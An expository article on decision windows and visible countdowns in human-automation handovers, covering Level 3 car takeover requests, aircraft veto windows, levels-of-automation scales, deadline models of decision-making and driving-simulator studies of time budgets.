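# Deadlines and Visible Countdowns in Human-Automation Decisions

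## What a decision window is and why systems set one

Some cars can drive themselves on motorways while the person in the driver's seat reads or watches a film. When such a car reaches a situation it cannot handle, such as roadworks or the exit the driver wants, it sounds a signal for the driver to take the wheel. Suppose the driver has ten seconds to respond. If the driver responds in that time, they take back control. Otherwise, the car slows to a stop.

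Those ten seconds are a decision window, the fixed time a person has to respond before a default outcome occurs. The default outcome is what happens if the person does nothing, in this case the stop. The car may also give a countdown, which is any display of the time left, such as a number, a shrinking bar, a series of tones or a spoken count. Engineers have built, modelled or proposed similar windows for aircraft, power stations and weapons as well as cars. These windows vary considerably in length, but a window's length means little unless one also knows the default outcome.

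### What happens when nobody answers

The car in the example uses conditionally automated driving, in which the car does everything and the person may look away but must take over when asked. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this Level 3. The signal to the driver is called a takeover request. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of cars that keep their lane by themselves at up to 130 km/h, calls the request a "transition demand" and its duration the "transition phase". If the driver has not taken over by the end of that phase, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", a procedure meant to keep the danger to its occupants and other traffic low. The automation therefore stays in charge if the driver does not respond, but only long enough to reach a safer state. The driver needs the ten seconds to put the phone down, look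 up, work out what is happening and start steering. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in that time.

Silence has nearly the opposite meaning in a veto window, where the automation carries out its own plan unless somebody stops it. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a system of roughly this kind for combat aircraft. When the computer predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it gives a "pull-up" warning. A pilot who pulls up hard keeps control. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes over and flies the escape manoeuvre. Some aircraft have a more literal veto window for loss of cabin pressure. A warning starts a countdown, and unless the crew cancels it or takes some positive control action, the aircraft sidesteps and descends rapidly by itself. A crew given ten seconds will spend them judging whether the machine's plan is a bad one. If they are still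 undecided when the time runs out, the aircraft descends, whether or not they would have chosen that.

In other cases the offer lapses. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, issues an instruction to climb or descend when it predicts a mid-air collision, and Inagaki notes that the pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. TCAS cannot fly the manoeuvre itself, so if the pilots do nothing, the aircraft carries on as before and the advice goes out of date. They may also ignore the advice on purpose when they are sure it is wrong, since TCAS sometimes issues unnecessary advisories. In a system like this, a ten-second window would be the time for which the advice stays useful, and letting it pass amounts to refusing the advice.

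The harm done by too short a window depends on the kind of window. If a veto window is too short, the automation does things that people would have stopped. Drivers who get too little time take over badly, or the car stops in traffic when they could have driven on. If an offer lapses too soon, people lose help they would have accepted. An experiment on one kind of window is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both last ten seconds.

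A simple calculation shows how much the default can matter compared with the length of the window. Suppose a driver answers a ten-second request with probability *p*. If the car's automation switches off when time runs out, nobody is driving in the remaining 1 − *p* of cases. If it stays in control and stops safely, those cases end with a stationary car. If *b* is the value of a controlled stop and *c* is the harm from a car with nobody in control, the safe stop improves the expected outcome by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*) without giving the driver any extra time. This assumes that *p* is the same under both designs, but a driver who knows that the car will stop anyway might answer less often.

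### The scale of automation levels

The veto window has a well-known place in the theory of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and the report introduced a scale of ten levels of automation. Sheridan simplified the wording in 1992. In outline, the version that Inagaki reproduces runs as follows:

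1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person "a restricted time to veto" and then carries it out.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
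10. It decides and acts alone.

At level 5, called management by consent, the automation acts only after the person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the person objects. The difference matters little for a person who answers promptly, but a slow person holds the machine up at level 5 and loses the chance to decide at level 6. Inagaki therefore places the boundary of human authority between these two levels. The person remains the final authority up to level 5, while designs at level 6 and above break the principle, common in aviation, that the person should always have final authority.

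Other writers also distinguish automation that waits for approval from automation that proceeds unless vetoed. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, treats automation as a subordinate to whom a supervisor delegates tasks. With "approval" authority, the subordinate must submit a plan and wait. With "override" authority, it may proceed until the supervisor steps in, perhaps after an agreed lag, which is a veto window. Miller warns that the supervisor may not be able to intervene in time, and that a late intervention may itself destabilise the system. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, reduces the scale to five levels for weapons. At the third level, a program selects a target and a person must approve the attack. At the fourth, the person has only a restricted time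 to veto it. Sharkey's ideal is the first level, at which a person deliberates about the target before any attack begins. One concern about management by exception is overreliance, which means accepting what the automation proposes when it is wrong.

The scale has been a convenient vocabulary for almost fifty years, but its value as a design guide is much more doubtful. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, report that Sheridan himself wrote in 2018 that he never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation". He cited the levels that US regulators use for automated cars as an example of levels that do not suit their context. (SAE, which defined those levels, also disclaims prescriptive use, stating that its scheme "imposes no requirements".) Canellas and Haga object that levels specify who does what but not how the person and the machine should work together,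 including how to support a driver at the moment of takeover. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in complex plants, question whether such models predict well enough to help designers. They agree with a colleague, David Kaber, that results probably depend on more than how people process information, likely including trust and teamwork.

These objections seem right for decision windows. Level 6 includes a restricted time but doesn't specify how long it should be or whether the person should see it. The scale also has no obvious place for a takeover request, because its levels describe a computer proposing an action, whereas a car's takeover request is a prompt for the person to act. A designer who chooses level 6 has set the default outcome but still has to design nearly all of the window.

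### Why the time is fixed

Physics often sets the limit. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot must abandon the take-off before the aircraft reaches a certain speed. Above that speed, the rule is to continue the take-off. Inagaki puts the available time at one or two seconds, during which the pilot has to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it warrants stopping, and pull back the throttles. Process plants respond over minutes or hours, as the National Academies' *Supervisory Control Systems* points out, so their decision windows can be orders of magnitude longer.

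Sometimes there is no time for a decision window. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), Marcie Langelier of the US Navy discussed collision avoidance on the Triton, a large drone piloted from the ground. Two aircraft can close on each other quickly, and the radio link and computers both add delay. The Navy therefore planned to put the avoidance system on board and let it act at once, then inform the pilot as soon as possible, which is level 7 on the ten-level scale. The Aegis system on warships has a fully automatic mode for a similar reason, since an operator may not have time to complete the necessary actions.

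People also need a minimum amount of time to decide, which favours a longer window. ARI, an American advocacy body, has proposed requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack it authorises. ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* argues that with less time than that, human judgment becomes presumptively unreliable in many settings. Such a minimum stops the machine from acting too soon but, unlike a deadline, lets the person take longer. A fixed veto window sets both a minimum and a deadline, because the automation waits until the time is up and then acts unless the person has vetoed the action. If the physical limit is shorter than the time people need, no window length can satisfy both, and the designer has to change something else.

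A second reason for a limit is that other work is waiting. If a machine needs approval for each step, every later step waits for the person too, and the person may have the least attention to spare when an answer is most urgent. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who observed that somebody with the capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no aid. Inagaki also reports a computer simulation in which Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki modelled part of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power station. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 and varied the reliability of the operators and of the automation. Level 6, which gives the person a limited time to veto, had the shortest expected time to finish the sequence. Level 7, at which the automation acts first and informs afterwards, had the lowest mental workload. The operators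 were modelled, so this is evidence about how waiting affects the procedure, not about how real people behave when a veto window is open. It still supports a time limit fairly well, because the person keeps a chance to object and the procedure continues if no objection comes.

Systems also set a time limit because the person may be unable to answer. A driver may have fallen asleep, or a crew in a depressurised cabin may have lost consciousness. The automation usually cannot tell such a person from one who is thinking hard or one who never noticed the request, so it treats them all alike once the window closes. Because this rule is crude, the default action needs to be tolerable in the worst of these cases. If the driver is asleep, for example, the car should stop at the roadside rather than continue with nobody in control.

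The last reason is predictability. At the same workshop, Bill Kaliardos of the US Federal Aviation Administration argued that designers must build in standards and predictability, and that automation at any level is more prone to failure without them. Langelier asked when a pilot or controller should be able to override the machine and in what order the steps should follow. A fixed window settles part of this. Users can learn how long they have, and an inspector can trigger a request, leave it unanswered and check that the system responds correctly and on time. The United Nations regulation depends on such checks, since the manufacturer must show a technical service the car's fail-safe response before approval.

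A fixed decision window is predictable, but it doesn't adapt to the operator. In a passage on measuring workload, Inagaki remarks that a rule tuned to an "average" operator suits neither the operator with capacity to spare nor the one already at the limit. Similarly, a fixed number of seconds will presumably be too long for some people and too short for others, and too long or too short for the same person on different days.

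### A limit with and without a countdown

A system can set a limit for any of these reasons without showing the time. The car can stop after ten seconds whether or not the dashboard shows a countdown. The limit determines when the default takes effect, while a countdown changes only what the person knows about the limit and perhaps how the person feels. A countdown might help a driver pace the takeover, or it might add to time pressure, the felt stress of having too little time. People can feel strong time pressure under a generous limit and hardly any under a tight one. A designer can also show a timer that reaches zero with no consequence.

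The difference between a time limit and a visible countdown matters a great deal when interpreting experiments. Suppose one group of drivers gets ten seconds with a countdown, another gets five seconds without one, and the first group drives better. The extra time or the display may have helped, but the result can't separate their effects. Comparing five seconds with ten, with no display in either group, measures the effect of length. To measure the countdown's effect, the experimenter has to give everyone the same limit, such as ten seconds, and vary only whether people see the time left. Testing short and long windows, each with and without a countdown, can also show whether a display that helps in a long window does harm in a short one.

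A countdown usually adds light or sound, which may speed people up simply by catching their attention, so the comparison group without a countdown should get an equally noticeable alert that carries no information about time. People may also already know how long they have, either because an experimenter told them at the start that they have ten seconds or because they learned it from a dozen requests of the same length. They can roughly estimate the time left on their own, so a countdown display helps them less than it helps a driver facing a takeover request for the first time.

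## What theory predicts when people know the deadline

Someone who knows they have ten seconds to respond still has to decide when to answer. Answering early gives up the chance to gather more evidence, and waiting too long may mean missing the deadline. Sequential sampling models describe this trade-off precisely enough to predict how a time limit should affect a decision. With an extra assumption about how well people keep time in their heads, the models also predict how a countdown should affect it.

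### Gathering evidence up to a threshold

In a sequential sampling model, a person chooses between two answers using evidence that arrives a little at a time. Suppose a pilot must judge whether an automatic descent is justified and initially considers yes and no equally likely. Each moment spent looking at the instruments gives a clue that points to the right answer 55% of the time. A clue for "yes" multiplies the odds of yes by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and a clue for "no" divides them by the same number, so the pilot only needs to track how many more clues favor one answer than the other. When that difference reaches a threshold, the pilot stops looking and gives the answer with more clues.

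A higher threshold makes the answer more accurate but slower. If the pilot waits for a lead of 11 clues, the answer will be right about 90% of the time but will take 88 clues on average. If the pilot waits for a lead of six, the answer will be right about 77% of the time and will take only 32 clues on average.

*Sequential analysis*, the branch of statistics behind these models, is usually traced to Abraham Wald (*Grab It Before It's Gone*, 2025). Wald's test sets two fixed thresholds and needs the fewest samples on average for a given accuracy. Psychologists mostly use a continuous version called the drift-diffusion model, in which the balance of evidence *x* follows *dx = A dt + c dW*. *A* is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the right answer, and *c dW* is random noise, which is why the same person can get the same problem right once and wrong the next time. People can move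 their thresholds. According to the review *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders*, the threshold depends on whether instructions stress speed or accuracy, on familiarity with the task and on confidence.

Without a deadline, the best threshold stays constant. A pilot who reaches odds of three to one after two seconds faces the same problem as one who reaches them after twenty, so the same threshold applies to both. A deadline changes this because the second pilot may have no time left to improve on those odds.

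### Why the threshold should fall

Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, worked out the best policy when time can run out. They gave a wrong answer a cost of 1, each unit of time a small cost *c*, and a missed deadline a cost *d*. The person tries to minimise

P(wrong answer in time) + *c* × (expected time used) + *d* × P(deadline missed).

The solution works backwards from the deadline. At the last opportunity the person should always answer, since even a guess is wrong only half the time and Frazier and Yu assume that missing the deadline is at least as bad as guessing. One step earlier, another look is worthwhile only for someone still nearly undecided. With two steps left, it is worthwhile over a somewhat wider range of beliefs, and the range keeps widening back to the start. The required confidence therefore falls as the deadline approaches, so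 someone who would wait for 90% confidence early in the window should answer with much less near its end.

If the person is unsure when the deadline will come, the threshold should start to fall earlier, because time could run out at any moment. In Frazier and Yu's simulations, a wider spread of possible deadlines made the thresholds fall sooner. So did a heavier penalty for missing the deadline, though the shift grew only in rough proportion to the logarithm of the penalty. They predict that people with a less reliable sense of time will answer earlier and make more mistakes. They did not model a display, but their results imply that a countdown would let a person keep a high threshold for longer, because it removes most of the uncertainty about when time runs out.

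Two of the assumptions matter for real decision windows. One is that the deadline never becomes less likely to arrive soon as time passes. That would fail for a driver who knows that requests last either four seconds or ten but cannot tell which kind this one is. If four seconds pass without the deadline arriving, the driver knows it won't arrive until ten.

The assumption about the cost of a miss is more troublesome, because that cost depends on the default outcome. Frazier and Yu point out that if running out of time costs less than guessing, a person may prefer to let the time run out, and the range of beliefs that justify waiting may even widen. A driver whose car will stop safely by itself could be in this position. In a veto window, a pilot who thinks the automation's plan is sound loses nothing by letting the time run out, so only a veto has to arrive in time. The falling threshold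 should then apply only to vetoes.

The best time to decide also depends on whether delay has a downside. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026), a paper in statistical theory, considers a test that must finish by a known deadline and gets no reward for finishing early. When the data follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, the best test uses all the data and never declares a result before the deadline. Few people wait like that, since most have something else to do, but waiting is the right choice in the limiting case where delay has no downside and the deadline is certain.

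A signal that the deadline is about to arrive can also reduce the uncertainty, without a continuous display. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a theoretical work on decision-making with limited computation, calls this signal a "herald". Somebody who responds to the herald at once meets the deadline, while further deliberation may improve the decision but risks missing it. A tone two seconds before the end of a window could serve as a herald, and the person would not have to watch anything while waiting for it.

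### What an imperfect sense of time costs

A worked example gives an idea of how much a countdown could be worth. Suppose the limit is ten seconds and the person knows this but has no display. Errors in judging time grow roughly in proportion to the interval, so let the standard deviation be 15% of the time the person aims for. Suppose also that the person wants to miss the deadline at most 1% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the aim *m* has to lie 2.33 standard deviations before the deadline:

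*m* + 2.33 × 0.15*m* = 10, so *m* = 10 / (1 + 2.33 × 0.15) ≈ 7.4 seconds.

With a countdown display, the person no longer has to estimate the time, and the main remaining error is in the movement of the hand or foot. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, the latest safe time to aim for is 10 − 2.33 × 0.2, or about 9.5 seconds. The countdown adds about two seconds of usable time without changing the limit.

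Those two seconds would improve accuracy only slightly. If evidence arrives at a steady rate, its strength relative to the noise grows with the square root of time, so a person who would be right 90% of the time after 7.4 seconds would be right about 93% of the time after 9.5. The time gained also shrinks quickly as the limit gets shorter. With a two-second limit and the same assumptions, counting the movement error in both cases, the display adds only about 0.2 seconds, and reading it could easily take longer than that.

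The 15% figure is a reasonable assumption. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) cites a typical value of about 12%, at which a driver without a display would aim for 7.8 seconds. A driver who has never had a takeover request may not know the limit at all, and their error could be far larger.

### Do people lower their thresholds?

Karşılar and colleagues also tested Frazier and Yu's predictions directly. Ten people watched a cloud of dots, 16% of which moved together left or right, and pressed a key to report the direction. In some blocks they could take as long as they liked. In others they had 0.8 seconds or one second, and if they missed the deadline, the dots vanished, a buzzer sounded and they earned nothing. The experimenters measured each person's sense of time separately by asking them to reproduce intervals of one to about four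 seconds.

The deadlines clearly changed behaviour. Among responses faster than 0.8 seconds, accuracy was 96% in the sessions without a deadline and 90% with either deadline, and people missed fewer than 2% of the deadlines. But most of the more distinctive predictions failed. If people lower their thresholds almost to nothing, answers given just before the deadline should be close to guesses. In the last twentieth of a second, people were still right 78% of the time under the shorter deadline and 76% under the longer one, although only four people gave enough late answers to be included in the longer-deadline figure. People with a poorer sense of time did not start to lose accuracy sooner, and some of the correlations ran in the opposite direction. Karşılar and colleagues also showed by simulation that a threshold that stays constant within each decision could produce the modest decline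 they saw.

A simpler account fits these results. People who know that time is short may set a lower threshold at the start and keep it there. Karşılar and colleagues suggest that adjusting the threshold during a decision of less than a second may be impossible or not worth the effort. It is unclear what people do when they have ten seconds, which gives them much more time to notice the deadline approaching.

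Some evidence points the other way. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, 21 people judged moving dots with either no deadline or one of 1.4 seconds, and the penalty for missing the deadline was ten times that for a wrong answer. Under the deadline, the median response time fell from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and accuracy fell from 87% to 78%, while the typical participant missed almost no deadlines. The paper attributes the change partly to an urgency that builds up within each decision, which has much the same effect as a falling threshold. Half of the answers came in the first half of the window. Some of this will be sensible, since a person who has seen enough has no reason to wait, but the safety margin looks wide even with so large a penalty.

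### Changing what one looks at

In the simple models, a hurried person sees the same evidence as anyone else but stops sooner. People choosing among several options can also change what they look at. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) studied this in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, an early version of an article they published in 1988. Sixteen students chose from sets of four gambles, each with four possible payoffs. The payoffs and their probabilities were hidden in boxes on a screen that opened only while the mouse pointer was on them, so the computer could record what each student looked at and for how long. On half of the problems, the students had 15 seconds.

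With the time limit, the students worked faster, spending 0.49 seconds on each item instead of 0.67. They opened 17 boxes on average instead of 35, and gave slightly more of their time to the most likely outcome. They also seemed to change strategy, comparing the gambles one outcome at a time instead of working through each gamble in full. The evidence for this change is the weakest, because one measure of it narrowly missed statistical significance, though another reached it.

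Changing strategy can be a good response to a time limit, because when time is very short it is usually better to know a little about every option than a lot about one or two. In the same report, Payne and colleagues simulated ten decision rules and cut them off after a fixed number of mental steps. They scored the rules on a scale where choosing at random earned 0 and the most thorough rule, which weighs every feature of every option, earned 1.0 with unlimited time. Under the tightest limit, the thorough rule's score fell to about 0.2 in one setting, because it had examined some options thoroughly and others not at all. The score of a rule that discards options failing on the most important feature, then moves to the next feature, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56 on average.

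In a further experiment, ten other students had 25 seconds. They too worked faster, but they showed little sign of concentrating on the most important information and no sign of changing strategy. Payne and colleagues suggest that as a time limit tightens, people first speed up, then become selective, and only then change strategy. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between two small groups. For someone taking over from a machine, the most tempting change of strategy may be to accept whatever the machine proposes. Experiments on AI advice examine this possibility directly.

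In the first half of the session, the students chose worse with the 15-second limit than without it, but with practice they chose almost as well by the second half. Somebody who meets a takeover request twice a year gets no such practice, and may keep choosing as poorly as the students did at first.

The experiment can't show whether the time limit or the clock caused these results, because the timed problems had both and the untimed problems had neither. The clock, in the corner of the screen, gradually disappeared as the 15 seconds passed.

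### Stress and the cost of watching a clock

The calculation of usable time leaves out the time and attention that looking at the countdown takes away from the decision. If each look takes half a second, four looks use up the two seconds that the display was supposed to add. Tones or a spoken count leave the eyes free, but they may still interrupt thought.

The calculation also leaves out stress. People can feel time pressure even without a deadline. *When time is money* reports experiments in which delay itself was costly. People generally adapted well, but those conditions could also mislead them, and they did worse when the goal was accuracy than when it was saving effort. Stress and shortage of time may also make each other worse. In a study of 42 people described in *Stressed and rushed?*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, the sort of stress that precedes a job interview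 had little or no effect on the quality of decisions until the researchers added time pressure. If a countdown raises stress, it may therefore do the most harm in windows that are already too short.

Hallez and Rebecchi argue in *Evaluation and Time Constraint* that keeping track of time without a clock also uses attention that the task needs. They gave 49 children, mostly aged seven or eight, three mathematics tests. One had no time limit. The other two stopped after five minutes, and in one of these a timer on the board showed the remaining time as a shrinking red disc. The children knew about the limit in both timed tests, so comparing those two isolates the effect of the display unusually well.

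The children gave more correct answers and reported less anxiety when they could see the timer. The gain in correct answers was small and passed only a one-sided statistical test, so the result on anxiety looks firmer. But the children filled in the anxiety questionnaire after hearing the instructions and before starting work, so it shows only that the prospect of having a timer was reassuring. It didn't measure how they felt as the red disc ran out. The timer also helped less when a child was weaker at ignoring distractions, as one would expect if the display itself can distract.

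In another experiment, reported in *The impact of clock timing on VDT visual search performance*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 21 adult students count the letter E among many Fs for four minutes with no clock, a clock counting up or a countdown. The students worked faster with either clock than with none, with no detectable difference in accuracy and no clear difference between counting up and counting down. They had not been told about the clocks beforehand, so they may have learned the time limit, as well as the time left, from the countdown. In later sessions, every search had its own countdown, set from each student's earlier speed. With the shortest countdowns, the students searched faster but less accurately and reported more fatigue. Because all of these sessions had a countdown, that result concerns the length of the time limit rather than the presence of a countdown.

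Both experiments gave people many small problems within one long period, so working faster meant finishing more of them. A ten-second takeover involves only one decision, and making it early may mean thinking less about it. A clock that helps people pace themselves on a five-minute test could therefore still rush a driver.

### Two rival predictions

Frazier and Yu's model and the timing example predict that a countdown lets people use more of the window. People who can see the time left should take longer on hard problems and answer more accurately or miss fewer deadlines. Their responses to easy problems should change little, since the evidence reaches the threshold long before the deadline. The benefit should be largest in long windows and among people who judge time badly or do not know the limit.

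The other prediction is that a countdown makes people rush. Because they keep seeing that time is short, they set a lower threshold from the start, check less and answer sooner than the limit requires. Accuracy should then fall even though the limit has not changed, and it should fall most when people are already under stress. Faster answers alone would not show that people are rushing, because a countdown also frees them from keeping time in their heads, which might let them decide faster without losing accuracy.

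Both predictions could be true for windows of different lengths, since a countdown might help over thirty seconds and do harm over three. The effects of lengthening a driver's time budget (the time between a takeover request and the point at which the automation reaches its limit) don't establish either prediction, because a longer budget changes the window itself. Experimenters need to record accuracy and missed deadlines as well as response times, because a driver who takes over at nine seconds instead of seven may have spent the extra two seconds studying the road or watching the countdown.

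## Simulator experiments on how much time drivers are given

Driving simulators have produced much of the evidence on how the length of a response window affects people, because an experimenter can bring every driver to the same hazard with exactly the same number of seconds left. In a typical session, the simulated car drives itself while the driver works on a secondary task, often on a tablet, that takes their eyes and thoughts off the road. The car then issues a takeover request because of something ahead, such as a crashed vehicle, roadworks or a motorway exit. The time budget is usually the time the car would take to reach that point at its current speed. The experimenter varies the budget and records how quickly and how well the driver responds.

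Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers on such experiments and divided the driver's response to a takeover request into three stages. The driver first notices the request and looks up, then decides what to do and starts doing it, and finally carries out the manoeuvre. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input, so it leaves out the manoeuvre itself. Experimenters judge the quality of a takeover by how hard the car brakes or swerves, how far it strays from the centre of its lane, how close it comes to a collision and whether it collides.

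Researchers don't measure takeover time consistently. Cao and colleagues list ten rules for deciding when the driver has acted, one of which counts a 0.25-degree turn of the steering wheel while another requires 10 degrees. Thirty of the papers timed how long drivers took to switch the automation off, which can take only the press of a button. A half-second difference between two papers may therefore reflect only how they measured takeover time, so comparing time budgets within a single experiment is safer.

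### Five seconds against seven

*Take over!* by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) reports an early comparison. In the experiment, 32 BMW employees sat in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. The experimenters told them that the system was flawless and needed no watching, and the drivers worked on a visually demanding task. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a crash in their lane. At that moment a tone and a dashboard icon signalled them to take over, without showing how much time was left. The crash was five seconds away for half of the drivers and seven seconds away for the rest. Each driver faced it only once, so nobody could learn from an earlier attempt.

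Gold and colleagues excluded four drivers who had already noticed the accident, which left 15 in the five-second group and 13 in the seven-second group. Drivers given five seconds first braked deliberately after 2.06 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds did so after 3.10. They first steered deliberately after 2.27 and 3.65 seconds, respectively. Drivers with two extra seconds therefore braked about one second later and had about one second more for the manoeuvre.

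The drivers with less time acted sooner but generally did worse. They braked more often and checked their mirrors and blind spot less often, and three of them unnecessarily stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Seven seconds was also a tight limit. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, and the drivers avoided a second crash partly because the experimenters had left the middle lane empty.

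These differences come from a handful of drivers. The highest combined acceleration from braking and swerving averaged 6.81 m/s² with five seconds and 5.67 m/s² with seven, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both averages were much higher than those of 13 people who drove the same route by hand and met the same crash without a warning tone. Their peaks averaged 2.89 m/s² when the crash came into view five seconds ahead and 1.78 m/s² at seven. Drivers coming back from the tablet with seven seconds therefore handled the car more roughly than manual drivers with five. The groups were small, but two more seconds did not seem to make up for the time spent not driving.

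### Why a fast takeover may be a poor one

Some of the roughness is simple mechanics. A car that travels at speed *v* and starts to brake *t* seconds into a budget of *B* seconds has a distance of *v*(*B* − *t*) left. To stop within that distance it needs a steady deceleration of

*a* = *v* / (2(*B* − *t*)).

At 120 km/h, a driver who is given five seconds and starts braking after 2.06 seconds must decelerate at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time. A driver who is given seven seconds and starts braking after 3.10 seconds needs 4.3 m/s², about a quarter less, despite reacting about a second later.

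A quick response can also mean that the driver hasn't looked. Someone who swerves after two seconds without checking the mirror has a short takeover time but may hit a car in the next lane. Gold and colleagues regard heavy use of the brake as a sign that the time budget was too short, because drivers who can't yet decide what to do slow down to gain time. Braking is sometimes the right response, but in this experiment the next lane was free and steering around the crash was the smoother option.

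Measures of quality have similar problems. Experimenters often record the minimum time to collision, which is the shortest time, at any point in the takeover, in which the car would hit the obstacle if it kept its current speed. A larger value means a lower risk of collision, but a driver can achieve one by braking so abruptly that the takeover is unpleasant and endangers the traffic behind. Experimenters therefore need several measures to judge which time budget was better.

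### The same speed but a smoother takeover

Du, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density*, ran a larger experiment in which the time budget affected how well drivers took over but not how quickly. Eighty students each took over eight times in a simulator that didn't move. The events included a cyclist in the lane, a construction zone and a sensor failure on a bend. Du and colleagues gave drivers either four or seven seconds, and also varied the difficulty of a memory task and the amount of oncoming traffic. The request was the spoken word "Takeover", and no display showed the time left.

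Takeover time, averaged over the other conditions, was 2.25 seconds with the four-second budget and 2.29 with the seven-second one. But peak acceleration fell from 3.4 m/s² with four seconds to 2.5 m/s² with seven, and peak jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, fell by a little under a third. The students also felt slightly readier with the longer budget (76 versus 70 on a 100-point scale). Since every student experienced both budgets, differences between people cannot easily explain these results.

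Du and colleagues suggest that every scene looked urgent, so the students reacted by reflex however much time they had. Another possible explanation is that the simulated car switched its automation off as soon as it made the request, so nobody was driving until the student acted, and the students had been told to take over immediately. In the BMW simulator, the automation stayed on until the driver steered or braked. A driver can safely take a second to look around while the car is still holding its lane, but not once the automation is off. The automation's behavior during the window may therefore matter as much as its behavior at the end.

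In the four events that required a lane change, the average minimum time to collision also improved, from about 1.3 seconds with the shorter budget to 3.0 with the longer one. But students with the longer budget started three seconds further from the obstacle and responded just as quickly, so they would have kept a larger margin even if they had driven no better. Du and colleagues also left crashes, the worst takeovers, out of these averages, so the true difference was larger if the shorter budget caused more crashes.

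### When there is nothing to avoid

Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, tested longer time budgets without a hazard. Thirty-seven drivers travelled through simulated towns and countryside at 70 km/h, and the car alerted them 4, 8 or 12 seconds before it was due to stop driving itself. They took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel and then drove by hand for 40 to 60 seconds. Every condition included a countdown of the time left, so the study could compare time budgets but could not measure the countdown's effect.

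On average, drivers pressed the button with 1.27 seconds left of the four-second budget, 4.61 left of the eight-second budget and 8.27 left of the 12-second budget, so they took about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds to respond. Tripling the budget added only about a second to the average response. Part of that increase is probably due to the experiment's design, since a slow driver can take six seconds to respond when given 12 but not when given four.

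Drivers felt more hurried with four seconds than with 12, but the time budget had no detectable effect on where they looked, how steadily they kept their speed or how they steered. Gomaa and colleagues still recommend 12 seconds in complex surroundings and eight in simple ones. Their results hardly support such specific numbers, because they found no sign that the budget's effect depended on the surroundings. The feeling of hurry is a reason to allow more than four seconds. The road had no obstacle, so the experiment could not detect the main harm seen in the other two, that a short budget leaves too little room for the manoeuvre.

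The three experiments differ in what drivers did with additional time:

| Experiment | Time budget | Average time to respond | Time left at that point | Was the time left shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues (first braking) | 5 s | 2.06 s | 2.94 s | No |
| | 7 s | 3.10 s | 3.90 s | No |
| Du and colleagues (first steering or pedal input) | 4 s | 2.25 s | 1.75 s | No |
| | 7 s | 2.29 s | 4.71 s | No |
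| Gomaa and colleagues (button press) | 4 s | 2.73 s | 1.27 s | Yes |
| | 8 s | 3.39 s | 4.61 s | Yes |
| | 12 s | 3.73 s | 8.27 s | Yes |

The BMW drivers used about half of the extra time before they acted, the students used almost none, and the drivers with a countdown used about an eighth. Sequential sampling models offer a possible explanation, which is that waiting is worthwhile only if another look could change the answer. The BMW drivers had to choose between braking and swerving while the automation kept control, so looking longer had some value, whereas drivers who only had to press a button had nothing to decide. This explanation is speculative because the experiments also differed in their hazards, displays and definitions of a response.

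### What the wider literature shows

A meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that drivers given longer time budgets generally took longer to take over and performed better, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). The BMW experiment fits both findings, but the experiment with 80 students fits only the one on performance.

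A pattern across studies can mislead, however, because a short time budget usually comes with a hazard that is visibly close. In the classification Liang and colleagues use, a collision risk eight seconds away or less is high urgency and one at least 15 seconds away is low urgency, so the budget and the urgency are nearly the same thing. Drivers may respond faster because they know they have less time or because they see a wreck in front of them. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review in which drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to resume control, depending on how absorbed they were in another task. A takeover time measured in an emergency is therefore a poor estimate of the time drivers would choose to take.

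Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found no takeover time that holds in general. In one large collection of results, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers must vary even more. The review lists 23 factors that affect takeover time, including the secondary task, the traffic and the driver's drowsiness. Studies sometimes disagree about a factor's effect. One found that older drivers took longer than younger ones, while another found no significant difference.

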